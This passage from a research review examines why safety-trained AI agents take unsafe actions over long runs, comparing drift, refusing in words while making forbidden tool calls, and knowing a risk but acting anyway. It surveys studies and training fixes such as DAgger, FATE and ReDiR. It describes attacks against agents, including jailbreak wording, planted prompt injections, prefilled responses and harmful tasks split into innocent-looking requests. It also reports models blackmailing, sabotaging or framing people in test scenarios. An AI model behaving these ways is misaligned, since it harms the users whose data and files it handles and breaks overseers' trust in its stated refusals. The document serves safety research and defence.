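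A similar reminder might help the agent if the surrounding program repeated before each step that the user wants only files unchanged for 365 days. But Serval's reminder was always correct, which is hard to ensure when the program doesn't know where the agent went wrong. Extra text can also do harm. When Serval instead repeated the ledger's full rules before every record, the model made errors in recognising duplicate records within 25 steps in all eight runs. A developer who repeats the safety rules at every step should therefore check how else the agent's behaviour changes.

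### What carries over to safety

These experiments measure running totals, answers to questions and refusals of impossible tasks. None of them trains an agent in a safe habit, such as asking before deleting, and then checks whether the agent keeps the habit after it makes a mistake.

The model might not ask, because it chooses whether to ask the same way it chooses the next total, by predicting what comes next given the history. If wrong totals in the history make another one more likely, careless actions could likewise lead to more carelessness.

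However, the earlier mistakes in these histories were of the same kind as the later ones the researchers measured, such as wrong totals or wrong answers. A mistyped number may have less influence on whether an agent deletes something without approval, because the two mistakes have much less in common. A habit of asking might also depend mainly on the action the agent is about to take, so the agent could ask about the 140 files without noticing that they are the wrong ones. Longer histories also don't always make agents less safe, since the untuned models in the SODA tests became safer after a series of ordinary tasks.

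The fatal-error test is more relevant to safety because the right response was to stop, although the only harm was a made-up answer. It gives good reason to doubt that an agent will stop when a safety check fails, unless its training has covered such failures. But because the environment caused the errors, the test doesn't show how the agent's own mistakes affect whether it stops.

A direct test could give a safety-trained agent the same listing of 140 files with three different histories:

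| History before the listing | What is unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| The agent searched for 365 days, and the folder really does contain 140 old files | The long listing |
| A colleague searched for 36 days and handed the task to the agent | The long listing and someone else's mistake |
| The agent searched for 36 days | The long listing and the agent's own mistake |

The tester would record how often the agent asks before deleting in each case, and compare this with how often it asks after the usual twelve files. If it asks less often even when the 140 files really are old, the long listing alone weakens the habit. If it asks less often after its own mistake than after the colleague's, that would be evidence of self-conditioning in a safety decision. The tester would need to repeat the comparison with several tasks and wordings, because a handover from a colleague also changes the conversation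 in other ways.

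## Other explanations for unsafe rollouts

A safety-trained agent can act unsafely in its own runs even without drift. Its training may have changed what it writes without changing which tools it calls. It may recognise a danger and go ahead anyway, or it may have copied safe actions without learning when they apply. Safety tuning can also make an agent worse at using tools, as it did with Qwen3-4B tuned on AgentAlign. All of these problems would lower a rollout score, but a tester could also find them by scoring a single action from a well-chosen history.

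### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals in text, and a model that has learned to write a refusal may still make the harmful tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models from leading developers for this. The study gave each model mock tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law, and asked it to do things it should not do, such as handing over patient records. In five of the seven scenarios per field, the request used a known jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get around safety training. The study used fixed rules to detect forbidden tool calls and a text search to detect refusals in the agent's final message. It counted a run with both as a "gap".

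Every scenario was repeated with three sets of standing instructions. The neutral version told the agent to use its tools to help. The cautious version added a reminder to check that each call was authorised, and the eager version told the agent to call the relevant tools before responding.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, cautious | Gap, neutral | Gap, cautious | Gap, eager |
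|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% | 8% |

Even with the cautious instructions, 219 of about 4,500 runs contained a gap. The rates were higher among runs that ended in a refusal. With the eager instructions, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Under those instructions, however, the agent was supposed to call tools before answering, which partly explains the forbidden calls. With the cautious instructions, the share of refusals that followed a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek.

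In these cases, the agent's words and actions may disagree only because it recognised the problem too late. The final message comes after all the tool calls, so the agent may have opened the records, seen what they were and then declined to pass them on. In real use, the call could still do harm.

The forbidden-call rates also depend on how often a model uses tools. With the neutral instructions, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. Each model avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of the runs where it made at least one call. In most of the fields, any call to a tool that read data was forbidden, so an agent that used its tools had little chance of passing.

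*RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) found almost no gap between models' text and their tool calls. It tested four models on 400 scenarios in areas such as email, financial transactions and system administration. In 1,600 runs without any safeguard, there was one mismatch (0.1%), in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to loosen the permissions on a sensitive file while calling the tool to change them to a different, still inappropriate setting.

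Verma and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference: newer models may be more consistent, their scenarios separated safe from unsafe actions more clearly, and they counted only refusals written alongside the call. Newer models can't be the whole reason, because both studies tested GPT-5.2, which had a gap in 21% of Cartagena and Teixeira's neutral runs and in none of Verma and colleagues' 400. The definitions probably matter a lot, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final message and ignored the refusals that Verma and colleagues counted.

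A low gap rate doesn't make an agent safe. In the runs without a safeguard, Verma and colleagues measured an unsafe-action rate of 10.6%, and almost none of the unsafe actions came with a refusal in the text. They also tested their own safeguard, which read only the agent's text and could block its tool calls. It cut Claude's unsafe rate from 8.0% to 2.4%, but GPT-5.2's only from 8.0% to 7.2%. Claude's text therefore seems to predict its actions better than GPT-5.2's does.

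Tests with no earlier steps give stronger evidence that this problem doesn't require drift. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and in versions with tools available. They then counted how often each model made an unsafe tool call on the requests it had refused in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call on those same requests |
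|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The agent had taken no earlier actions, so it had no mistakes of its own to build on. However, the tool versions also named particular tools and worded the request differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of having tools. Command R's low rate is less reassuring than it looks because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

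*Before Retrieval Begins* reports a small 2026 pilot in which training to refuse in text also made some open-weight models withhold the tool call, without changing the harmless behaviour the pilot tested. The training did not carry over cleanly to every model.

When an agent refuses and then acts unsafely, this looks more like drift, because the refusal becomes part of the history. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven models one openly malicious task each. Six objected in words, but four of them then made tool calls that the test didn't allow. Yu and colleagues call this "safety drift", although they don't show that the agent's earlier steps caused the later ones.

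The experiment's program kept the agent running for up to ten turns, even after a refusal. In an agent loop like Codex's, a plain refusal would have ended the run. Even a constant 8% chance of a forbidden call on each of ten turns would produce at least one such call in 57% of runs, about the same as the experiment's four out of seven. One run per model isn't enough to distinguish a growing risk from a constant one. The scoring was also strict, since merely reading a file counted as a failure.

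An agent fine-tuned on safe tool use should have a smaller gap between what it says it would do and what it does, because the SFT loss covers its tool calls. But a careless comparison could still make it appear to drift. Suppose a tester gives the shared-folder agent a demonstrated history and asks what it would do next, and it replies that it would check with the user. If the tester then scores its tool calls in rollouts, the agent may seem to have stopped checking with the user, when it had only ever said that it would.

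### Recognising a risk and taking it

Models also take risks that they can identify when someone asks. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, built three tests from the same set of risky runs. They first had several agents attempt tasks in ToolEmu, a test environment where a language model simulates the results of tool calls. From 934 runs, they kept 328 that contained a risky action and weren't near-duplicates. They used each one in three ways:

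1. In the knowledge test, the model reads a short, general description of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky. One description has an agent freeing up disk space by deleting files without checking whether they matter.
2. In the identification test, the model reads the full record of the run and says whether it is risky.
3. In the execution test, the model takes over the run just before the risky action and continues the task. A language-model judge scores its safety from 0 to 3, and only a 3 is a pass.

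The table gives the pass rates for five of the nine models. The last column shows the results of repeating the execution test with safety guidelines added to the prompt.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% |
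| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% |

The nine models' execution pass rates ranged from 4.9% to 25.6%. Each model was continuing a history it had not produced, so its own drift can't explain these rates. The safety guidelines also raised the pass rates, even though the earlier steps stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed three times as often with the guidelines, and its average helpfulness score also rose, so it wasn't simply refusing more.

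The size of the difference between the tests is less reliable. Every item in the knowledge and identification tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The execution test required a perfect safety score and used only situations where at least one agent had already acted dangerously. Both choices make the difference look larger than it would be on a typical mix of tasks.

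Adding a separate check helped more than the guidelines did. Tang and colleagues had the same model review each proposed action, using a general description of the situation, and send risky ones back for another attempt. This raised execution pass rates to between 45% and 80% for the eight models. So the models could often use what they knew about a risk to judge a proposed action, even if they hadn't used it when choosing one.

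These models are old by October 2026. For newer ones, the closest evidence is the next-action test by Shang and colleagues, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its scenarios and safety standard were different, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of cases where the agent could safely do what the user wanted, and in 27% to 40% of cases where it couldn't and should have objected, asked or suggested something else. Models that developers had tuned for safety were unsafe on 25% to 48% of all items. These failures came at fixed points in recorded runs, where the agent had no chance to drift, so safety tuning can leave many unsafe choices in place even without drift.

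Shang and colleagues also had judges read the reasoning that each model wrote before it acted. Models were generally safer when they treated something as a concern, but about half of Llama-3.1-8B's actions were still unsafe when it spelled out the harm that could follow. The most common unsafe pattern, though, was to carry out the request without mentioning any risk. This fits with Tang and colleagues' results, because a model may recognise a danger when asked about it but overlook it while working on a task.

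Small changes in the situation also affected whether the agent acted safely. In one set of variations, the researchers removed a safeguard that let someone review the action before it took effect. Of the 86 cases where the agent had acted safely with the safeguard, it acted unsafely in 45 without it. The shared-folder agent might likewise ask before deleting when the folder's owner is online but not when the owner is away, even if its search was correct.

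### Learning the safe action without the reason

The actions in a set of demonstrations can fit several different rules. If the shared-folder agent has seen only short lists of files, it could learn to ask before deleting a short list, or to ask before deleting anything someone may need. Both rules would match every demonstration, but only the second would protect the 140 files.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran into a problem of this kind when they were trying to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). Their main score is the average rate of misbehaviour in three such tests, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

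The researchers first generated training scenarios that closely resembled the tests. They used a language model to remove every response in which the agent took the unethical option, which left about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. They then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt, for instance to be transparent and to think carefully about the role of AI agents. They filtered these responses the same way and deleted the extra instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to explain why the unethical option was wrong, while the earlier ones often just ignored it.

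| Extra training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Filtered responses | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Filtered responses with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The agent behaved well in both 30-million-token datasets, so filtering for good behaviour wasn't enough to produce the larger improvement. The datasets differed slightly in size, but the researchers got similar results when they cut each to exactly 8,000 examples. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the response itself, since they had switched off the model's separate thinking mode.

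The last row is the most surprising, because in those examples the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. To make them, a model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%. The rewrite may have changed more than the reasons, such as how thorough the answer was, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasons alone made the difference.

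*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* describes a much simpler experiment from 2026, in which a model trained on maths questions with boxed final answers mostly didn't box its answers to other kinds of question. When every training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the habit spread to other subjects. That sentence states a rule rather than a reason, but it removes the same ambiguity, because boxed maths answers alone don't show whether the rule applies only to maths.

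Kutasov and colleagues describe their result as a failure to generalise. They think Claude's safety training left gaps, and that in unfamiliar scenarios the model fell back on what it had learned in its original training, including stories about AIs that behave badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The name was in the prompt, so the agent saw it before taking any action.

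Drift could still have contributed to the 15%, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. The test scenarios were new to the model from the first prompt, so it could have acted unsafely without an earlier mistake. The researchers didn't compare the model's choices after demonstrated histories with its choices after its own histories. They also describe the plain filtered responses as "on-policy", so the weak result doesn't look like the usual difficulty of copying a different agent. The advice data contained no tool use, so it could hardly have taught the model to recover from its own bad steps.

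Training with reasons may still help against drift. An agent that understands why it should ask before deleting may apply the rule to the 140 files, however it came to have them. So an improvement after such training doesn't show whether the original problem was drift. The results also come mainly from Claude Sonnet 4 and a few test scenarios, and the researchers say they lack systematic evidence on how the methods work at other scales.

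### An experiment to separate the causes

A tester could compare these explanations by giving one safety-tuned model three kinds of history for the same tasks and scoring what it does next. It would work like this:

1. Choose tasks with a point where the agent could act safely or unsafely, such as just before deleting files. Some should closely resemble the training tasks and others should be new kinds of task. None should appear in the training data.
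2. For each task, collect a demonstrated history, a history from the model's own free-running rollout and a history from another model's rollout. All three should stop at the same kind of decision after about the same number of steps.
3. Present every history in the same format, as the agent's own past, and record the next action several times. Score the tool call itself, not just the words around it, and check for over-refusal.
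4. In a separate copy of the conversation, ask the model whether particular actions would be risky. Include harmless actions, so that always answering "yes" doesn't earn a perfect score.

The tester should compare histories of the same length because the untuned models in the SODA tests became safer as their sessions went on. The tester should also sample the model's own histories at random. Picking only histories from runs that ended badly would make the model's own histories look more dangerous than they usually are.

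Each explanation predicts a different pattern of unsafe actions:

| Explanation | Demonstrated histories | The model's own histories | Another model's histories | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe words, unsafe actions | High | High | High | The text refuses or promises to ask, but the unsafe call goes ahead |
| Recognising a risk without avoiding it | High | High | High | The model calls the action risky when asked |
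| Safe actions learned without the reason | Low on familiar tasks, high on new ones | The same | The same | The rate depends on the kind of task, even before the first action |
| Drift into unfamiliar states | Low | High | High if the states are equally unfamiliar | The rate rises as histories move further from the demonstrations |
| Self-conditioning | Low | High if they contain mistakes | High if they contain similar mistakes | Correcting the mistakes lowers the rate |

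Under the first three explanations, the source of the history doesn't matter, so the columns should differ little. Drift predicts a difference between demonstrated histories and the model's own, even on familiar tasks.

The other model's histories help show what causes that difference. Suppose the model acts unsafely after 5% of demonstrated histories and 15% of its own. If the rate is also about 15% after the other model's histories, the cause is probably unfamiliar states or mistakes in general. If it is only 5%, the cause must be something more specific in the model's own histories, such as a particular kind of mistake or written reasoning that repeats a misunderstanding.

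Unfamiliar states and mistakes will often occur together, so the tester would also need some histories that contain only one of them. The correct search that returns 140 old files is one example. Another could be a mistyped search that happens to return the usual twelve files.

The experiment would need about 140 independent histories of each kind to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 435 of each kind. Repeating the same history many times would measure its rate more precisely, but it wouldn't replace testing a wider range of tasks.

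## What training on the agent's own states reveals

Like swapping histories, training can test whether an agent's own past makes its next action less safe. If drift explains the failures, training the agent on the correct actions at states it reaches itself should help more than the same amount of training at demonstrated states. The choice of states should matter much less if the agent has a constant fault or never learned why the safe action was safe.

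Training on the agent's own states could still matter a little even if those states are familiar, because a teacher can see from the agent's own runs which steps it gets wrong, and practice on those steps helps. A fair test would therefore change only where the histories come from, and keep the teacher, the number of examples, the training loss and any filter the same. The closest tests to this use coding agents and measure how many bugs they fix. The safety studies change several things at once.

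### How DAgger works

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced, is the standard method for teaching at a learner's own states. It starts with a policy cloned from an expert's demonstrations and then repeats four steps:

1. The learner and the expert share control of new runs. At each step the expert acts with probability $\beta$, and otherwise the learner acts.
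2. At every state in these runs, the expert gives the action it would take, even if the learner's action was the one that went ahead.
3. The new pairs of states and expert actions join all the earlier data, and the learner trains again on everything.
4. $\beta$ falls, so the learner controls more of the next round.

Suppose the shared-folder agent types "36" in one of these runs. The expert would still type "365" in that state, and the ordinary demonstrations already contain that example. The next state includes the listing of 140 files, and the expert might respond by searching again, which the demonstrations don't show. If the agent deletes the files, the best next action is to tell the user and look for a backup. Developers would need to collect such runs in a sandbox, because the learner actually carries out its unsafe actions.

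The guarantee builds on Ross and colleagues' bound for recoverable mistakes, in which the extra cost of a run is at most $u\epsilon' T$. Here $\epsilon'$ is the rate of mismatches in the agent's own runs, which cloning doesn't directly control. For simplicity, suppose the learner controls every run, and let $\epsilon_i$ be the mismatch rate of round $i$'s policy on its own states. The argument has three steps:

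1. Under certain conditions, training on all the data so far is "no-regret" learning. Over $N$ rounds, the average mismatch rate then approaches $\epsilon_{\text{best}}$, the lowest rate that any single policy could have achieved on the same states:
$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon_i \le \epsilon_{\text{best}} + \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0.$$
2. At least one of the $N$ policies must do as well as the average.
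3. Putting that policy's mismatch rate into the earlier bound gives
$$\text{Cost}(\pi) \le \text{Cost}(\pi^*) + u\,T\,(\epsilon_{\text{best}} + \gamma_N).$$

In the earlier example, the agent takes 50 steps with a 1% error rate, and one wrong action adds at most 3 to the cost ($u = 3$). The total added cost is again at most 1.5, plus a remainder that shrinks with more rounds.

The guarantee is less certain to hold for language-model agents. The no-regret conditions restrict the shape of the training loss, and large neural networks don't generally meet them. A single policy also has to match the expert on all the collected states, which may be impossible if the expert knows more than the agent does. DAgger also doesn't reduce $u$, so an action that nobody can undo remains just as harmful.

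Theory doesn't say that DAgger must beat cloning either, since under Foster and colleagues' conditions cloning already avoids the extra cost of longer runs.

### DAgger for coding agents

Li and colleagues adapted DAgger to language-model agents that fix software bugs. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model from the same family. Li and colleagues trained the students on 2,338 tasks and tested them on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports with tests that check the fix.

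The table compares DAgger with SFT on the teacher's successful runs and with on-policy distillation, in which the student controls every run.

| Training | Who acts while collecting data | Bugs fixed, 4B student | Bugs fixed, 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| SFT | Teacher | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | Student, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
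| DAgger | Both, mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller student fixed about 20 more bugs after DAgger than after SFT, and the larger one fixed about 30 more. The first difference could be due to chance, but the second is less likely to be.

The smaller student's divergence from the teacher rose again late in SFT but stayed near 0.10 with DAgger, which is also consistent with drift as the explanation.

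On-policy distillation trains only on the student's own states, yet the smaller student fixed only about two more bugs with it than with SFT. Li and colleagues attribute this to a "cold start", in which a weak student's early runs go wrong so quickly that most of the teacher's feedback is on states from which the student can't recover. After about 3,000 training samples, the distilled student fixed 13 of a subset of 100 bugs, compared with 20 for DAgger. The most useful states may therefore be ones that contain the student's mistakes but from which the task can still succeed. The loss function could also explain the gap, because distillation matches token probabilities while SFT and DAgger train on the teacher's chosen action.

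SFT and DAgger also differed in how they filtered data. SFT used only runs that passed the software tests, while DAgger used the teacher's action at every state, including states in failed runs. Li and colleagues matched the number of training samples when they compared the methods during the smaller student's training, so DAgger's advantage there didn't come simply from having more data. But part of it could come from dropping the filter. Keeping $\beta$ at 1 in every round would have tested this, because the teacher would have controlled every run, producing unfiltered demonstrations.

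### Letting the teacher finish the run

In the fourth row of the table, the student acts for a random number of turns and the teacher completes the task. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) call these runs "on-policy expert corrections" and report relative gains of 14% and 13% over ordinary imitation on SWE-bench Verified. A relative gain of 14% would raise a success rate of 20% to about 23%. In Li and colleagues' version, the relative gains over SFT were 7% for the smaller student and 17% for the larger one.

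A long continuation can show a whole recovery, which a single corrected action can't. In the shared folder, the teacher might take over with the 140-file listing on the screen, repeat the search with the right number, look up the owners, ask the user and delete the nine files. The agent would then have examples of asking the user and of what to do after the user answers.

The disadvantage is that the teacher soon returns the run to states much like those in its own demonstrations, except that the history still contains the mistake. A student that made another mistake after the second search would again be in a state the data doesn't cover.

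DAgger keeps the teacher's continuations short. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the teacher acts for an average of two turns before the student acts again, which gives the student more chances to make new mistakes and the teacher more chances to correct them. DAgger beat the longer continuations by 2.8 points with the smaller student and 2.5 with the larger, or about a dozen bugs each. Drift should produce a difference in this direction, but one this small could easily be due to chance.

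All of these gains are in fixing bugs. An agent that learns to recover from a failed edit doesn't necessarily learn to ask before deleting someone's files. In RT-SAFE, the nearest safety result from simulated control, adding a policy's own runs to the training data reduced collisions but also doubled the amount of data.

### Safety training on a model's own responses

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares safety training on fixed demonstrations with safety training on a model's own responses. The models wrote only text and used no tools, so each "state" was an unfinished response.

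The fixed demonstrations came from ThinkSafe, an existing method in which the model is instructed to refuse harmful prompts and then trained on the refusals that a safety classifier accepts. In the on-policy method, the model writes a response without the instruction, while a frozen copy of it receives the instruction. Training then moves the model's token probabilities towards the copy's at every point in the response. If the model starts to comply with a harmful request, it therefore learns what a more cautious version of itself would write next.

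Across five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the on-policy method scored an average of 4.0 points higher on a measure that combines harmful responses with over-refusal. It also scored 3.0 points higher on tests of reasoning and coding.

The most relevant results are for "prefilling" attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful response and the model has to continue it. To respond safely, the model must recover from a bad start. On-policy training made these attacks less successful against all five models. For two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the success rate fell from 14.3% to 3.6% and from 8.2% to 0.4%. Against an attacker that kept rewriting its prompt, on-policy training helped two of the five models and made the other three more vulnerable.

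This result is consistent with the idea that practice on its own unfinished responses teaches a model to abandon a bad one. But the two methods also use different losses, and matching the copy's probabilities for every possible token gives the model more information than a single demonstrated token does. For harmless prompts, the copy also had an instruction to be helpful, which the fixed demonstrations lacked. This difference may explain some of the reduction in over-refusal. Applying the probability-matching loss to the fixed demonstrations would have helped separate the benefit of the loss from the benefit of training on the model's own states.

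The safety decision also came very early in these responses. The original 0.6-billion-parameter model and its more cautious copy differed most in the first ten tokens and much less after about thirty. But an agent's dangerous action may come many steps into a task, after far more opportunities to drift.

### FATE: repairing the agent's own failures

FATE, the method that Yin and colleagues published in May 2026, applies on-policy training to agents that use tools. By default it runs for two rounds, each with five stages:

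1. **Failure.** The current agent attempts a set of training tasks. Automatic checks pick out runs in which it followed an attacker's planted instruction, helped with a harmful request, refused a legitimate one or used a tool incorrectly.
2. **Repair.** The same model receives the task, its failed run and feedback from the checks, and writes eight corrected runs.
3. **Checking.** Where the task is executable, the software carries out each corrected run from the task's starting state. The checks score it for security, usefulness, avoiding over-refusal and valid tool use.
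4. **Filtering.** FATE discards any repair that falls below a threshold on usefulness, over-refusal or tool use. It also discards a repair if another is at least as good on all four scores and better on one. A weighted score then favours the most balanced of the repairs that remain.
5. **Update.** The model trains on the selected repairs by SFT, and then by RL on newly written repairs. The updated agent starts the next round.

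The thresholds prevent the safest-looking repair from being a blanket refusal. For example, when an attacker interferes with a legitimate task, a repair must score at least 0.6 for usefulness.

The table gives the main results for Qwen3-8B on tasks outside the training set. The first two measures come from AgentDojo and the third from AgentHarm.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Harmful requests carried out |
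|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 13.2% | 71.9% |
| SFT on the failed runs | 83.4% | 10.8% | 75.0% |
| Longer training without FATE | 78.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| The agent's own repairs, unfiltered | 62.1% | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| Repairs by a stronger outside model | 56.8% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| FATE without RL | 57.2% | 36.1% | 17.2% |
| FATE | 54.0% | 39.2% | 12.5% |

FATE made the agent much safer without making it refuse more. Unnecessary refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2%, and success on ordinary tasks rose from 74.2% to 83.6%.

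Yin and colleagues report that FATE reduced successful attacks by 33.5% and harmful compliance by 82.6% "compared with strong baselines", but these figures match the comparison with the untrained model. In their main comparison with other defences, FATE allowed 54.0% of attacks to succeed, about 2% lower in relative terms than the 55.2% allowed by the best alternative, a tool filter. On harmful requests, it reduced compliance by about 56% compared with the best alternative, a prompting method that reuses lessons from past failures.

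FATE's results are weak evidence about drift, mainly because the agent and the outside model both repaired the agent's own failed runs, so the comparison changes who wrote the repairs but not where they started. A test of drift would need another baseline, in which the agent trains on an equal number of demonstrations from an expert who completes the same tasks from scratch.

Who wrote the repairs also mattered less than whether they were filtered. Full FATE reduced successful attacks by 2.8 points and harmful compliance by 4.7 compared with the outside model's repairs, and by 8.1 and 15.6 points compared with unfiltered self-repairs. The small advantage over the outside model's repairs may come from RL. Without RL, FATE did about as well as those repairs, and Yin and colleagues don't say whether the agent trained on them also had an RL stage.

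The figures for unfiltered repairs may not be reliable either. On all four reported measures, they are the same to three decimal places as the figures for FATE with a quarter of its usual checking budget. Two different experiments, each averaged over three training runs, would rarely agree so closely.

FATE's repairs restart each task from the beginning, so training on them could make the mistyped search less common, but it wouldn't give the agent practice at continuing from the 140-file listing. The improvement could therefore come from extra practice on tasks the agent finds hard, whether or not drift caused the original failures.

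### Safe actions taught partway through a run

*Reassembling Distributed Risk*, from August 2026, comes closer to training on the agent's own states. It addresses attacks in which a user splits a harmful task into several requests that look innocent. The user might first ask for a function that returns a delete command, then for one that returns the name of the top-level folder, and finally ask the agent to run the two together.

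The researchers ran an undefended agent on 55 tasks of this kind and cut its runs just after the user's final request. They dropped two of the resulting 78 histories in which the harm had already happened. To get safe actions, they showed the same model each harmful goal as a single explicit request and sampled eight responses. They kept responses that refused and properly ended the task, using a second language model to check the refusals. They then matched these responses to the histories and excluded cases that needed no correction, leaving 36 safety examples from 21 tasks. They added 20 harmless examples to preserve the agent's ordinary behaviour.

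The training left the agent's own model frozen and produced a small add-on, ReDiR, that reads the history before each action and inserts eight learned vectors into the model's input. The table gives results on 295 tasks in eight tool environments absent from the training data.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, with ReDiR | Safe stops, with ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|
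| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 6.1% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 0.0% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 85.8% |

A safe stop means the agent deliberately ended the task before any harm occurred, so an agent that got stuck doesn't count. ReDiR caused no unnecessary refusals on 50 harmless tasks. It helped less on AgentDojo, where it cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-9B from 20.7% to 13.1%.

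The histories contain the agent's own tool calls and their results, but the researchers collected them only once, from the undefended agent. ReDiR affects every action the defended agent takes, so that agent may reach different states from those in the histories.

A bigger limitation is that the danger in these histories comes from the user's requests. The agent learns to recognise a harmful plan from its parts and stop, but it doesn't learn to notice its own mistakes in a legitimate task, or to correct them and carry on. A shared-folder agent that stopped at the 140-file listing would be safe, but it wouldn't have removed the user's old files.

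The experiments also didn't compare these histories with demonstrated ones or another agent's. One comparison tested safe actions written by different models, using Qwen3.5-9B as the agent and 30 harmful tasks. No attacks succeeded when the agent's own model had written the safe actions, compared with one for a larger Qwen model, four for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 11 for Kimi K2.5.

Who wrote the training actions therefore seems to matter much more here than in FATE, but drift probably isn't the reason, because the gap appears even on the histories used for training. On those histories, the agent stopped safely only 66% of the time when trained on Kimi's actions, compared with 94% when trained on its own model's. It may be hard for the small add-on to make a frozen model imitate another model's style.

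The same tests include a rare comparison between single-step and rollout scores for one safety-trained agent. Qwen3.5-9B with ReDiR stopped safely 95% of the time when given fixed histories from tasks outside the training set, and 92.5% of the time in full runs in the eight new environments. If drift had undone much of its training, the rollout score should have been far lower. However, the two tests may not have used the same mix of tasks. Stopping also often takes only one good decision, so the agent might do worse on tasks that require care over many steps.

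The researchers also tested whether a longer history weakens the defence. They inserted up to eight harmless requests before the final harmful one, and the agent carried them out with its tools. Two or three of 30 attacks succeeded at every length, with no upward trend. By contrast, the Qwen3-4B model tuned on AgentAlign became nine points less safe after five ordinary tasks. A nine-point change would be only about three of the 30 attacks, so this test could easily have missed it.
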